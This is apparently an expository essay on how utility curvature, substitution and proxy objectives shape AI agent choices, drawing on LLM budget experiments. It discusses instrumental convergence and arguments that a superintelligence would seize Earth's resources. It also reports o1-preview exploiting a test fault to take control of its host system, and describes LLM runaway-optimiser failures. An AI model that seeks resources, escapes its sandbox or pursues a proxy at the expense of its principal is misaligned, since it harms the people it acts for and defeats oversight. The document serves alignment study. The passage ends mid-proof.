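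Lin and colleagues use a reward that changes as the agent learns. At each stage, the reward for an action is its marginal utility at an estimate of the current frequencies. Under log x + log y, an agent that spends 80% of its steps on proofs would get a reward of 1.25 for a proof and 5 for a page. As it spends more of its steps on pages, the two rewards get closer.

An even split of frequencies doesn't guarantee variety in any single run, because the occupancy measure averages over runs. An agent could flip a coin once at the start and then make only proofs or only pages forever. Its expected frequencies would be 50:50, so it would get the same score as the agent that flips a coin at every step. Lin and colleagues prove their guarantees for a mixture of this type, which picks one of the learned policies at random. A modeller who wants variety within each run has to apply the curved function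 to that run's totals.

Uncertainty about the reward can also favour a mixture. Liu and colleagues train agents for the worst case within a set of possible objectives, and one of their experiments concerns the safety training of language models. Suppose the reward is either 1.00 for a proof and 0.99 for a page, or the reverse. The agent's worst case is 0.99 per step if it makes only proofs or only pages, and 0.995 if it splits its steps evenly between them. The mixture can do better because the minimum of the two linear objectives is concave.

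Developers more often get mixed policies by adding a term to the usual reward. An entropy bonus pays the agent for spreading its choices. A KL penalty, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, charges it for moving away from a reference policy π₀, and developers often use one when they fine-tune language models, to keep the new model close to the old one. In the single-state example, the agent with a KL penalty maximises

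Σ π(a) r(a) − τ × Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

where π(a) is the probability of action a and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy makes π(a) proportional to π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/τ). With an entropy bonus of the same strength, the formula is the same except that the reference gives every action equal probability.

Suppose the rewards are 1.00 for proofs and 0.99 for pages, and τ is 0.1. With the entropy bonus, the agent makes proofs about 52% of the time, and swapping the rewards lowers this to about 48%. Without the bonus, the same swap would move it from all proofs to all pages. If the bonus is replaced by a KL penalty toward a reference policy that makes proofs 20% of the time, the agent makes them about 22% of the time, or 18% after the swap. Under this penalty, the agent gives positive probability to exactly the actions that the reference policy sometimes takes.

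The mixture comes from the added term, since the reward is still a fixed amount per proof and per page. The mixture therefore depends on the size of the rewards relative to τ. If both rewards become 100 times larger while τ stays at 0.1, the agent with the KL penalty makes proofs more than 99.9% of the time, although its reference policy makes them only 20% of the time.

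## How diminishing returns and imperfect substitution produce mixed choices

Adding an entropy bonus to a linear reward makes an agent mix proofs and pages. An agent with a suitably curved utility function mixes them without the bonus. Like the linear agent, it moves compute to the use with the higher marginal utility, but each move narrows the gap between the two marginal utilities.

### Equal returns on the last unit of compute

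The linear agent's returns on a unit of compute, a₁/p₁ and a₂/p₂, stayed the same whatever it bought. With curved utility, the marginal utilities MU₁ and MU₂ take the place of the weights, and they depend on the bundle. As the agent moves compute toward the good with the higher return, the two returns get closer, and it stops where they are equal:

MU₁/p₁ = MU₂/p₂

A best bundle that contains some of every good is called an interior solution. At an interior solution, the marginal rate of substitution equals the price ratio p₁/p₂, so the indifference curve just touches the budget line.

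The agent with utility log x + log y has 100 units of compute to divide between x proofs and y pages. If proofs and pages each take one unit, the condition is 1/x = 1/y, and the agent makes 50 of each. If a proof takes two units, the condition becomes 1/(2x) = 1/y, and the agent makes 25 proofs and 50 pages. Raising the compute per proof by one per cent, from 1 unit to 1.01, lowers the number of proofs from 50 to about 49.5, and the number of pages stays at 50. The linear agent with nearly equal weights moved its whole budget after a change of that size.

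The condition that marginal utility per unit of compute be equal across uses finds the best bundle only if the gap in marginal utility shrinks as the agent moves compute to the use where it is higher. Under x² + y² the gap widens, and the 50:50 split that satisfies the condition is the worst point on the budget line. The condition can also fail at the optimum, as it does when the linear agent puts all its compute into one use.

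### From complements to substitutes

How far the mixture leans toward the cheaper good depends on how well one good can replace the other. The usual way to vary this is a family of functions with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, which *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) traces to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow and colleagues. For two goods,

U = (a·x^k + (1 − a)·y^k)^(1/k), with σ = 1/(1 − k)

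where a is the weight on the first good and k is at most 1. (Economists usually write ρ for k, but ρ was the discount rate above.) The marginal rate of substitution is (a/(1 − a)) × (y/x)^(1/σ). Setting it equal to p₁/p₂ gives the ratio in which the agent buys the goods:

x/y = [(a/(1 − a)) × (p₂/p₁)]^σ

If good 2 becomes one per cent dearer relative to good 1, the ratio x/y rises by about σ per cent. That is what the elasticity of substitution measures. Three familiar utility functions belong to the family:

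- At σ = ∞ (k = 1), utility is linear and the goods are perfect substitutes.
- As σ approaches 1 (k approaches 0), utility approaches x^a × y^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas function. It ranks bundles as a·log x + (1 − a)·log y does, and the agent spends the share a of its budget on good 1 at any prices.
- As σ approaches 0 (k goes to minus infinity), utility approaches the smaller of x and y. The goods are perfect complements, and an extra proof is worthless without a page to go with it. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of how well language models reason about microeconomics, uses a more general version in which the goods are useful only in a fixed ratio, as with one bicycle frame and two wheels.

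If the goods have equal weights and good 2 costs ten per cent more than good 1, the agent spends 1.1^(σ−1) times as much on good 1 as on good 2. The last column of the table shows how much of its budget the agent would give up to avoid losing access to good 2.

| σ | Share of spending on good 1 | Same share if good 1 is the dearer one | Budget given up to keep good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 52.4% | almost any amount |
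| 1 | 50% | 50% | almost any amount |
| 2 | 52.4% | 47.6% | up to 48% |
| 10 | 70.2% | 29.8% | up to 4% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 0.01% | less than 0.001% |
| ∞ | 100% | 0% | nothing |

Linear utility is the limiting case as the elasticity of substitution, σ, grows, and its jump from one good to the other is the limit of an increasingly steep response to relative price. Raising good 1's share of the budget from 10% to 90% requires the relative price to change by a factor of 81 at σ = 2, by 63% at σ = 10 and by only 4.5% at σ = 100. A modeller who replaces linear utility with σ = 100 therefore gets a formally interior solution but almost the same forecast. With 100 units of compute, the agent then makes about 0.007 pages, or none if it can make only whole pages.

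How high σ must be to make an agent nearly specialise depends on how unequal the goods are. Suppose both goods have the same price and the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2, as in the running example. The agent spends 60% on proofs at σ = 1, 88% at σ = 5 and 98% at σ = 10. With a ten per cent price gap, σ = 10 still produced a mixed choice, but here it produces a choice close to a corner. To predict whether an agent will specialise, a modeller therefore needs to estimate both the elasticity and how unequal the goods are.

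*Rethinking the Choice Behavior of Sugar Metabolism in Bacteria* (2026) uses the same family to compare theories of how bacteria choose between sugars. One theory is a linear program in which the cell uses only one sugar, which fits bacteria that use up one sugar before starting on the next. In a rival theory, the matching law, the cell divides its effort among several sugars. The matching law corresponds to σ = 1, but it also weights the sugars differently from the linear program, so changing σ alone does not turn one theory into the other. Economic models of agents that differ in σ often differ in their weights too, so comparisons between them should account for both.

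The result also depends on what the modeller counts as a good. *Balancing Costs and Utilities in Future Networks via Market Equilibrium with Externalities* (2025), which uses CES functions to allocate network resources, describes nesting one CES function inside another. Suppose an agent has utility √(x·y), where x is proofs and y is the total of French and German pages, and German pages cost one per cent more than French ones. The agent spends half its budget on proofs, half on French pages and nothing on German pages. Its behaviour therefore looks balanced if all pages are counted as one good, even though its choice of language is extreme.

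### Diminishing returns and imperfect substitution

Diminishing returns and mixed choices don't always go together, although writers often use the first to explain the second. Diminishing marginal utility means that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last. Imperfect substitution is about trades between goods. For example, an agent may demand more pages for each proof it gives up as its proofs run low. Four simple functions cover the possible combinations of these two properties.

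| Utility | Marginal utility of a proof | Pages the agent would give up for a proof | Choice at unequal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 1, constant | 1, constant | corner |
| log(x + y) | 1/(x + y), falling | 1, constant | corner |
| x·y | y, constant as x grows | y/x, falling | mixture |
| log x + log y | 1/x, falling | y/x, falling | mixture |

Under log(x + y), an extra proof lowers the value of the next proof and the next page by the same amount, so their relative value never changes. The agent with utility x·y chooses a mix of the two because, as it gives up pages to make more proofs, pages become more valuable and proofs less valuable.

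Diminishing returns lead to imperfect substitution when utility is a sum of separate terms, u(x) + v(y). Each good's marginal utility then depends only on the amount of that good. If at least one term has diminishing returns and neither has increasing returns, the number of pages the agent would give up for another proof must fall as it trades pages for proofs. If both terms use the same constant relative risk aversion curve, the elasticity of substitution σ is exactly 1/γ, so a curvature γ of 0.1 gives σ = 10 and a curvature of 0.01 gives σ = 100. The Keynes–Ramsey rule has the same structure, with dates in place of goods. Its growth rate, (r − ρ)/γ, is the elasticity of substitution between dates multiplied by the gap between the return r and the discount rate ρ.

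Outside that special case, evidence of diminishing returns is not evidence of imperfect substitution, or vice versa. For example, two agents might each choose between 100 units of compute for certain and a fair coin flip that pays 20 or 200, where a unit of either good, x or y, takes one unit of compute. The agent with utility log(x + y) refuses the flip, since its average utility would be about 4.15, compared with about 4.61 from the certain amount. Yet this agent buys only the cheaper good whenever prices differ. The agent with utility x·y splits any budget evenly between the goods, but it accepts the flip, which gives an average utility of 5,050, compared with 2,500 from the certain amount. Someone who has measured an AI system's aversion to risk in money therefore can't infer from this alone that it would spread its money over many projects.

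### When a corner survives

Diminishing returns in separate terms bend the indifference curves, but they don't guarantee an interior solution. The Inada conditions, named after the economist Ken-Ichi Inada, are a common way to guarantee one. They require that the marginal utility of a good rises without limit as its quantity nears zero and falls to zero as its quantity grows without limit. If each good has its own term and each term meets the first condition, the agent buys some of everything at any finite prices, because a small enough amount of a missing good would add more utility per unit of compute than more of any good it already has. Every curve with constant relative risk aversion and a positive γ meets both conditions, and a developer can give a training reward the same property.

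Consider an agent with three units of compute and utility ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y), where x is the number of proofs, which take one unit each, and y is the number of pages, which take five. Both goods have diminishing returns, but at zero pages the marginal utility of a page is finite (it equals 1). Once the agent has made three proofs, the marginal utility per unit of compute is 1/4 for proofs and only 1/5 for pages, so the agent spends all its compute on proofs. Solving the interior condition gives −0.1 pages, which also indicates a corner solution. With utility log x + log y, the same agent would make 1.5 proofs and 0.3 pages.

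The agent leaves this corner more gradually than it leaves the linear one. It starts to buy pages once its budget exceeds four units, and with 14 units it buys nine proofs and one page. If the price of a page falls instead, the agent with three units starts buying pages just below a price of 4, and at 3.9 it buys about 0.013 of a page. Its choice is extreme over a range of prices, but it changes continuously as the price falls.

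The 1 inside each logarithm can naturally be read as one unit of each good that the agent already has from somewhere else. On this reading, we should expect a corner whenever other people or systems supply the basics. The first Inada condition rules out corners by assumption. The condition is plausible for memory or electricity, without which an agent can do nothing, but it is hard to believe that an agent would buy the first thousandth of a translated page however high its price.

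The second condition matters when the agent's budget is large. Log x meets it even though it never stops rising, so the condition doesn't require satiation. Suppose utility is log x + log y + 0.01y, where x is proofs and y is pages. Pages violate the condition because their marginal utility never falls below 0.01. At equal prices, the interior condition is 1/x = 1/y + 0.01, so the agent never makes more than 100 proofs, however large its budget. Nearly all further increases in the budget go to pages, as they went to the linear good in Zheng's example.

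### Giving language models a budget

Experimental economists measure substitution by giving people many budgets with different prices and fitting a utility function to their choices. For social and food preferences, a common choice is the CES function, as in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025). Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied the method to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. In each round the model divided 100 points between two goods at given exchange rates. A set had 25 rounds with random prices, and the researchers ran 100 sets in each of four domains. The goods were:

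- payoffs from two risky assets
- payments today and in a month
- payments to the model and to a stranger
- meat and tomatoes

A sample of 347 Americans did comparable tasks.

The researchers pooled the choices and estimated the exponent k, which determines σ. The time estimates come from a weighted sum of powers, which ranks bundles in the same order as the CES function.

| Goods | GPT-3.5: k | GPT-3.5: σ | People: k | People: σ |
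|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.491 | 2.0 | 0.386 | 1.6 |
| Payments to self and other | 0.520 | 2.1 | 0.330 | 1.5 |
| Payments now and in a month | 0.466 | 1.9 | 0.981 | about 53 |

On these estimates, GPT-3.5 was far from linear. If one food cost ten per cent more than the other, GPT-3.5 would spend about 52% of its points on the cheaper one, and if one cost twice as much, about 66%. The human sample in the time task was the closest to linear in the experiment, perhaps because people can save money and so treat payments a month apart as nearly interchangeable. But near the linear end, a small error in the exponent k produces a large error in the elasticity σ. Lowering the human k from 0.981 to 0.971 would reduce σ from 53 to 34, and raising it to 0.991 would increase σ to 111.

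GPT-3.5's mixtures also depended on wording. Chen and colleagues first stated prices as "1 point = X units of commodity", then offered the same budgets with prices stated as "Y points = 1 unit". For food, the correlation between relative price and relative quantity weakened from −0.99 to −0.50. For payments to self and other, it became positive, so the model tended to buy more of whichever was more expensive. When the researchers offered 11 ready-made bundles instead of a free split, the model chose all of one good far more often. They suggest that phrases like "50-50 split" are common in text about dividing things, and "all or nothing" in text about picking from options. If that is right, a mixed choice may reflect the question's similarity to training text more than a trade-off between goods. The researchers did not estimate preferences for either variant because the choices were too inconsistent.

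The critical cost efficiency index is a standard measure of how consistent choices are. A score of 1 means that some utility function fits all the choices, and 0.95 means that one fits if the chooser may waste up to five per cent of each budget. In the main version, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.997 or more in every domain, while people's averages ranged from 0.963 to 0.985.

But a high score does not determine σ. An agent that puts 50 points on each good in every round scores 1 and looks like a Cobb-Douglas agent, while one that always buys only the cheaper good also scores 1 but looks linear. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out the theorem behind the index, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. If a set of budget choices fits any utility function under which the agent always wants a little more, it also fits a concave one. Budget data therefore can't show that an agent has increasing returns,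 as one with utility x² + y² does, so Chen and colleagues capped k at 1. Andrews suggests penalising language models for inconsistent choices during training, but this would not stop them from making extreme choices consistently.

This limits what can be learned about substitution from the most direct successor to the 2023 study, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). It repeated the risk and social tasks with four models, again with 100 sets of 25 rounds, and concentrated on consistency. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 in both domains. Two much smaller models, from the Llama and Qwen families, scored between 0.953 and 0.994. Offering 21 fixed options instead of a free split made no significant difference to the two large models but lowered the scores of the small ones, in Llama's case from 0.953 to 0.853 on the risk task.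 So larger models had overcome one of GPT-3.5's weaknesses by 2025, but we can't tell from consistency scores whether they would substitute more or less readily than GPT-3.5.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) did estimate a utility function, but one with a different shape. In its allocation games, most models split money equally between themselves and another player. The paper fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model, in which utility is one's own payoff minus a penalty proportional to the gap between the two payoffs. This function is made of straight pieces with a kink where the payoffs are equal, so an even split doesn't require smooth diminishing returns. If the penalty is 0.6 for each unit by which the agent is ahead, the agent equalises payoffs as long as it gives up less than 1.5 units for each unit the other player gains. Above that price, it switches abruptly to keeping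 everything. A CES agent with σ = 1 and equal weights would also split evenly at equal prices, but it would adjust gradually as the price changed, so distinguishing the two requires experiments that vary the price. Cook and colleagues also found that hiding the social context moved models toward maximising their own payoff.

In shopping experiments, language models behave closer to the linear end. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), language models and people each chose one product from an online shop. Price changed people's probability of choosing a product by 9.4 percentage points, but it came close to determining the models' choices when products had equal ratings. Buying a single item forces a corner choice, so this isn't evidence about how the models would divide a budget. The difference may not matter for the market as a whole. If each agent spends its budget on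 one product, and the odds of choosing good 1 over good 2 are (p₂/p₁)^(σ−1), total spending divides exactly as it would among CES agents that each buy a mixture, so a seller who sees only total sales can't distinguish the two.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that a language model's rule for sampling its next word is mathematically a random choice rule of this general kind, with the model's internal scores as utilities. They had twelve models pick one investment from a menu. The models ranked investments consistently, but how strongly they preferred one over another shifted when an option changed position or when the menu gained a clearly worse third option. Such shifts change the choice only when the model is nearly indifferent. Models are nearly indifferent between close substitutes at similar prices, so estimates of a high σ from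 menu choices are especially sensitive to the menu's layout.

If millions of shoppers delegate to the same few models, these small effects could add up. People's tastes differ, so even when each person buys only one brand, total demand spreads over many brands and responds smoothly to prices. Demand would lose some of this smoothness if near-identical agents did the buying. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews early evidence that shopping agents concentrate demand on a few products and that model updates can shift market shares substantially.

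It is also uncertain how far these estimates carry over to other tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gave models 15 standard preference tests and had them play three games in which private gain conflicted with a common good. It assigned the models 24 preference profiles and fitted utility functions to their choices in both the tests and the games. Preferences inferred from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. An elasticity of 2 between meat and tomatoes is therefore weak evidence about how the same system would divide compute between two projects.

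## Why diminishing returns do not make an agent stop

An agent with utility log x + log y, where x is proofs and y is pages, splits 100 units of compute evenly between the two. If someone offers it another million units, it takes them all and splits those evenly too. The curvature of a utility function affects how an agent divides its resources and which risks it takes, but the agent stops seeking more only if its utility stops rising.

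### Rising, levelling off and turning down

Suppose that proofs are the only good, and let n be their number. The three functions below all have diminishing returns.

| Utility | Marginal utility at n = 10 | at n = 100 | at n = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log n | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | none |
| 1 − 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 1, never reached |
| −(n − 100)² | 180 | 0 | −1,800 | 0, at 100 proofs |

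With free compute and no uncertainty, an agent with utility log n or 1 − 1/n makes as many proofs as it can, just as an agent with utility n would. The agent with utility −(n − 100)² makes 100 proofs and leaves the rest of its compute idle. Its utility function has a set point of 100 and falls on either side. Biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis, as when a body keeps its temperature near 37°C.

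Satiation alone constrains an agent less than a set point does. If utility is the smaller of n and 100, where n is the number of proofs, the agent neither gains nor loses from the 101st proof. All totals from 100 upwards are equally good, so the utility function doesn't determine where the agent stops. A set point, such as a utility of −(n − 100)², makes exactly 100 the best total, but it can also give the agent a reason to delete proofs. If someone else adds 30 proofs to the agent's 100, its utility falls from 0 to −900, and it can get back to 0 by deleting 30.

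### When a cost stops the agent

Suppose producing each proof reduces the agent's utility by c, perhaps because it uses compute that the agent wants for something else. The agent continues until the marginal utility of having another proof has fallen to c. With constant relative risk aversion γ, that happens at n = c^(−1/γ) proofs.

| Cost per proof (c) | Utility log n (γ = 1) stops at | Utility 1 − 1/n (γ = 2) stops at |
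|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Diminishing returns therefore make an agent stop when each proof has a cost. An agent with utility n would never stop at any of these costs, because each proof adds 1 to its utility, which is more than the proof costs. But an agent with diminishing returns stops later as costs fall, and a more capable agent presumably has lower costs. Mild curvature does little to limit the number of proofs. With γ = 0.25 and the lowest cost in the table, the agent stops at 10²⁴ proofs.

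For diminishing returns to make an agent stop, acquiring more must also use up something other than the resource it is collecting. If an agent uses 40 units of compute to acquire 100, it gains 60 and has reason to do the same again. It stops only when the next acquisition would yield less compute than it uses, which is also where a linear agent would stop.

### Ten paperclips

Giving an AI a small goal may not make it stop. Suppose its utility is 1 if ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, so that its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his argument that once the AI seems to have made ten paperclips, becoming more certain that it has is always worth more than doing nothing.

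Suppose the AI starts with a 1% chance of having miscounted, and each check halves that chance. The first check adds 0.005 to expected utility, the second 0.0025, and so on without end. If each check takes twice as much compute as the one before, 30 checks take about a billion times as much as the first. If using compute does not lower its utility, the AI would run all 30, although its utility can never exceed 1.

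The objection holds only if further checks keep reducing the doubt, use up nothing the AI values, and carry no risk. If each check lowers its utility by a millionth of a unit, the AI stops after 13. Risk may stop it earlier. After ten checks the chance of a miscount is about one in 100,000, so a plan to seize more computers isn't worthwhile if it is more likely than that to end with the paperclips destroyed. A deadline also helps, since an AI that must have ten paperclips at six o'clock gains nothing by checking at seven. Until six, though, it has the same incentives as it would without a deadline.

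A set point, such as a target of exactly 100 proofs, doesn't remove the agent's incentive to check its count. If the utility function is −(n − 100)² and the number of proofs n is uncertain, the expected loss is the squared average error plus the variance. An agent whose count is right on average but has a standard deviation of 3 still expects to lose 9 units of utility, and would gain from counting more accurately. The function penalises surplus proofs but doesn't limit how many computers the agent uses to count them.

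These are examples of what *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls instrumental convergence. Some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in existence is one, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for it later if it still exists. The thesis doesn't depend on the curvature of the utility function, but a large enough drawback or risk can outweigh an agent's reasons to pursue these means.

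Another proposal is to build a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. An AI that accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of ten paperclips can stop after its first count. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, objects that this design isn't stable, because building a maximiser is also good enough. The satisficer's rule allows either choice, so how likely it is to build a maximiser depends on how it picks among acceptable plans. Picking the plan that takes the least effort may not help, since, as Yudkowsky points out, the laziest plan might be to build hard-working servants.

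Maximisers have some protection against this kind of drift. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has reason to keep its final goals, because its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. A satisficer has less reason to stay moderate if a less moderate successor would also meet the threshold.

### Would a powerful AI leave Earth its sunlight?

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent AI would still lose something by leaving Earth alone, even with the rest of the solar system to use. He is replying to some enthusiasts for faster AI development, who argue that such AIs would spare Earth because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and the size of his fortune is no reason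 to expect him to give that money away.

Diminishing returns reduce the utility an AI loses by leaving a hole for sunlight to reach Earth, but not to zero. If its utility is log S, where S is the sunlight it collects, leaving the hole loses about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility, while doubling S gains about 0.69. An AI with no reason to leave the hole will therefore fill it, however steeply returns diminish. Yudkowsky is right on this narrow point that abundance isn't enough. But the loss is so small that a very weak reason to leave the hole would outweigh it.

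An AI might leave the hole if training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, gave it a weak preference for humanity's survival. Suppose this preference adds a fixed amount ε to the AI's utility if Earth keeps its light, making the total log S + ε. The AI then leaves the hole if ε is more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The curvature of an AI's utility function affects whether it spares Earth. Once the AI controls a thousand suns instead of one, leaving Earth its light reduces its utility by a thousandth as much under log S, and by a millionth as much under 1 − 1/S. Under linear utility, the loss stays the same however many suns the AI controls. If returns diminish fast enough, a slight but fixed concern for Earth will eventually outweigh this loss, while a linear AI that would not spare Earth at the start never will.

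The argument works only if the AI cares about humans and its concern is for something like what people want. Yudkowsky accepts that a caring AI could easily spare the energy to keep humanity alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But he doubts that developers can make an AI care. Having many goals wouldn't be enough either. If Arnault spent his fortune on random $77 projects, he could afford fewer than three billion of them, and any particular project would probably not be among them. A vague preference for humans might also take fewer resources to satisfy with a small colony than with a living planet.

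The appeal to trade relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, they end up with the same amounts of food, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. This argument needs a stronger assumption, that Sylvania will continue to exist and keep its land. Horses had no such guarantee when cars arrived, and many were slaughtered because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

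Trade would save Earth's sunlight only if humans could use that light to make something the AI values more than what it could make with the same light, and if the AI could not get that thing elsewhere with fewer resources. Diminishing returns make the first condition easier to meet, since a rich AI has little use for a bit more light, but they don't affect the second. In a variant of the argument, other powerful minds elsewhere in the universe reward the AI for sparing us. Those minds would have to exist, care about humans, learn what the AI had done and be able to reward it.

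An AI might also spare Earth if it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources. If its utility is log S and it already has the rest of the Sun's light, a tiny loss of something else it values would be enough. But the AI may come into conflict with us long before it has that much light. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even the energy in living matter is worth taking, because a faster start could let an AI reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach. It roughly estimates, from memory, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area.

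A young AI has few resources, so its marginal utility is high. Diminishing returns therefore protect humans least early on, when the AI and humans want the same things. Human resistance is also most likely to succeed then, which makes taking resources riskier for the AI. Gans's model of the paperclip story leaves out this risk by letting stronger agents take what weaker ones hold.

Yudkowsky also argues that even if moderate AIs are possible, developers won't stop at them. If an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He further argues that training on hard problems produces persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1-preview, which had to break into a target computer to retrieve a hidden text. The target failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another fault that gave it control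 of the host system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the text.

This is good evidence that a model may use unexpected means to finish a task. It is weaker evidence that models tend to seek resources, since the task was to get one flag and the passage he quotes describes no further steps after the model got it.

Finally, Yudkowsky expects that if training gives an AI a messy utility function with a hundred parts, at least one part will keep rising with more energy, which is enough to keep the agent seeking more. The arithmetic is plausible, since if each part independently had a 95% chance of being satiable, all hundred would be satiable only about 0.6% of the time. As with the linear good in Zheng's example, the part that never satiates would come to take up most of the budget as the agent grew richer. But the 95% is an invented figure, and nobody knows whether training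 produces utility functions of this kind. Yudkowsky infers that it does from the claim that functions without limits on space, time or effort are simpler, but a trained network need not be the simplest one that fits its training.

### Language models with set points

So far the agents have maximised their utility functions perfectly. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether real language models respect set points and diminishing returns when the reward has that shape. They used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024 that much stronger ones have since overtaken, and ran 10 trials of 100 steps each. At every step, the model saw the current state and its rewards as text and replied with one or two whole numbers. The benchmarks were:

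- Sustainability: the model harvests potatoes, and the more it leaves, the more grow back, up to a limit.
- One set point: the model eats to keep an internal level near its target while random shocks push the level up and down.
- Two set points: the same, with two independent levels.
- Diminishing returns: the model divides up to 10 units a step between two goods, and the more it has collected of a good, the less reward the next unit brings.

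Both models largely succeeded with one set point. On sustainability, one model let the potatoes reach their maximum and then harvested too few, while the other harvested too many but never wiped them out. The striking failures occurred when the models had two objectives.

In one trial with two set points, the model began sensibly and then started adding too much to one level. From step 31 it raised the amount it added by five units at a time, with a few interruptions, from 15 to 325. By step 99 that level was 10,984 units above its target. In the steps that the paper prints, it kept the other level within about ten units of its target. GPT-4o mini had a milder version of the problem. At step 67 it began adding five units a step to a level already 31 above target, and it finished 131 above. The models couldn't lower a level themselves and had to wait for random shocks to correct an overshoot,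 but they could have stopped adding.

With diminishing returns, both models often ended up collecting only one good. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku had collected 149 and 151 units after seven steps. From step 11 it put all ten units into the first good at every step, and it finished with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. If the reward had been logarithmic, the next unit of the second good would have been worth seven times as much as the next unit of the first. Telling the models in the prompt that it was beneficial to balance the totals helped a good deal, but in one trial GPT-4o mini still went from a 5:5 split to 0:10 within six steps and never went back.

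Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some trials went well to the end, but models that drifted usually did not recover. The drift happened while the conversations were still far from filling the models' memory.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several hypotheses for the failures. One is that training on linear sums of rewards may have taught models to neglect one objective. Another is that a model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent answers instead of following the instructions. Doses of 15, 20, 25 and 30 are an easy sequence to continue, and so is an endless run of "10, 0". A revised abstract of *BioBlue* proposes this second explanation and calls it an open question why the failures appear only with several objectives. The failures therefore do not establish that the models have a hidden linear utility function,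 and if the second explanation is right, they are weak evidence of what the models value.

The reward structure is a third possible explanation. In the set-point tests, the rewards included credit for consumption as well as a penalty for missing the target, and the prompt told the model to "optimise for the best rewards". A model that responded only to the credit could have kept eating to earn more of it.

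Rerunning the tasks without the record of earlier steps would help show why a model drifts. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the tasks don't strictly require that record, so a model that drifts because it copies its own earlier steps should improve without it, while one that really tends to maximise one quantity should still drift.

With so few trials, the study can show that these failures happen in very simple settings, but not how often. If five out of ten trials fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The study also can't show whether current models behave this way. The updated post by Pihlakas and colleagues lists related work by other teams but no rerun on newer models. The closest match is Vending-Bench (2025), in which language models ran a simulated vending machine business. Every model broke down in some runs, again with no clear link to a full context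 window, but those models are now old too.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training language models on curved rewards, using logarithmic functions, set points or, preferably, both. In related work, Pihlakas uses set points for needs that have a healthy range, and diminishing returns for goods that people can usefully stockpile. An agent that maximised such rewards would balance its objectives in the tests above. But the experiments don't test the proposal, because the curved rewards appeared only in the conversation, not in training. The developer would also have to choose the right targets, because an agent trained to hold a quantity at 100 when people need 200 would work against them once the quantity passed 100.

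## What happens to goods the objective leaves out

Many objectives leave some goods out. Suppose the agent with 100 units of compute can make x proofs, y pages and z explanatory notes that help people follow the proofs, and each item uses one unit. Its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wants all three. Notes are hard to count, so the developer gives the agent a proxy objective that includes only proofs and pages.

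| Agent's objective | Proofs | Pages | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2y | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| log x + log y | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| −1/x − 4/y | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 |

Diminishing returns make the agent balance proofs against pages, but they give it no reason to write a single note.

### Why the omitted goods fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. They describe the world by a list of attributes, which are numbers that measure the things the principal cares about. The model has four parts:

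- The principal's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and a state of the world is feasible only if C is zero or less. In the compute example, C = x + y + z − 100.
- Each attribute has a lower bound, which is zero for notes.
- The proxy is a continuous function of some of the attributes but not all, and it rises with each attribute it includes.

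The agent starts from some feasible state and moves through other feasible states, bringing the proxy to its highest possible value or as close as it can get. The model does not specify the agent's speed or route.

Their Theorem 1 concerns the state where this process settles, if it settles at all. Every attribute that the proxy leaves out is then at its lower bound. The proof is by contradiction:

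1. Suppose the agent settles on a state with ten notes.
2. Making slightly fewer notes lowers the cost and leaves the proxy unchanged, because notes do not appear in it.
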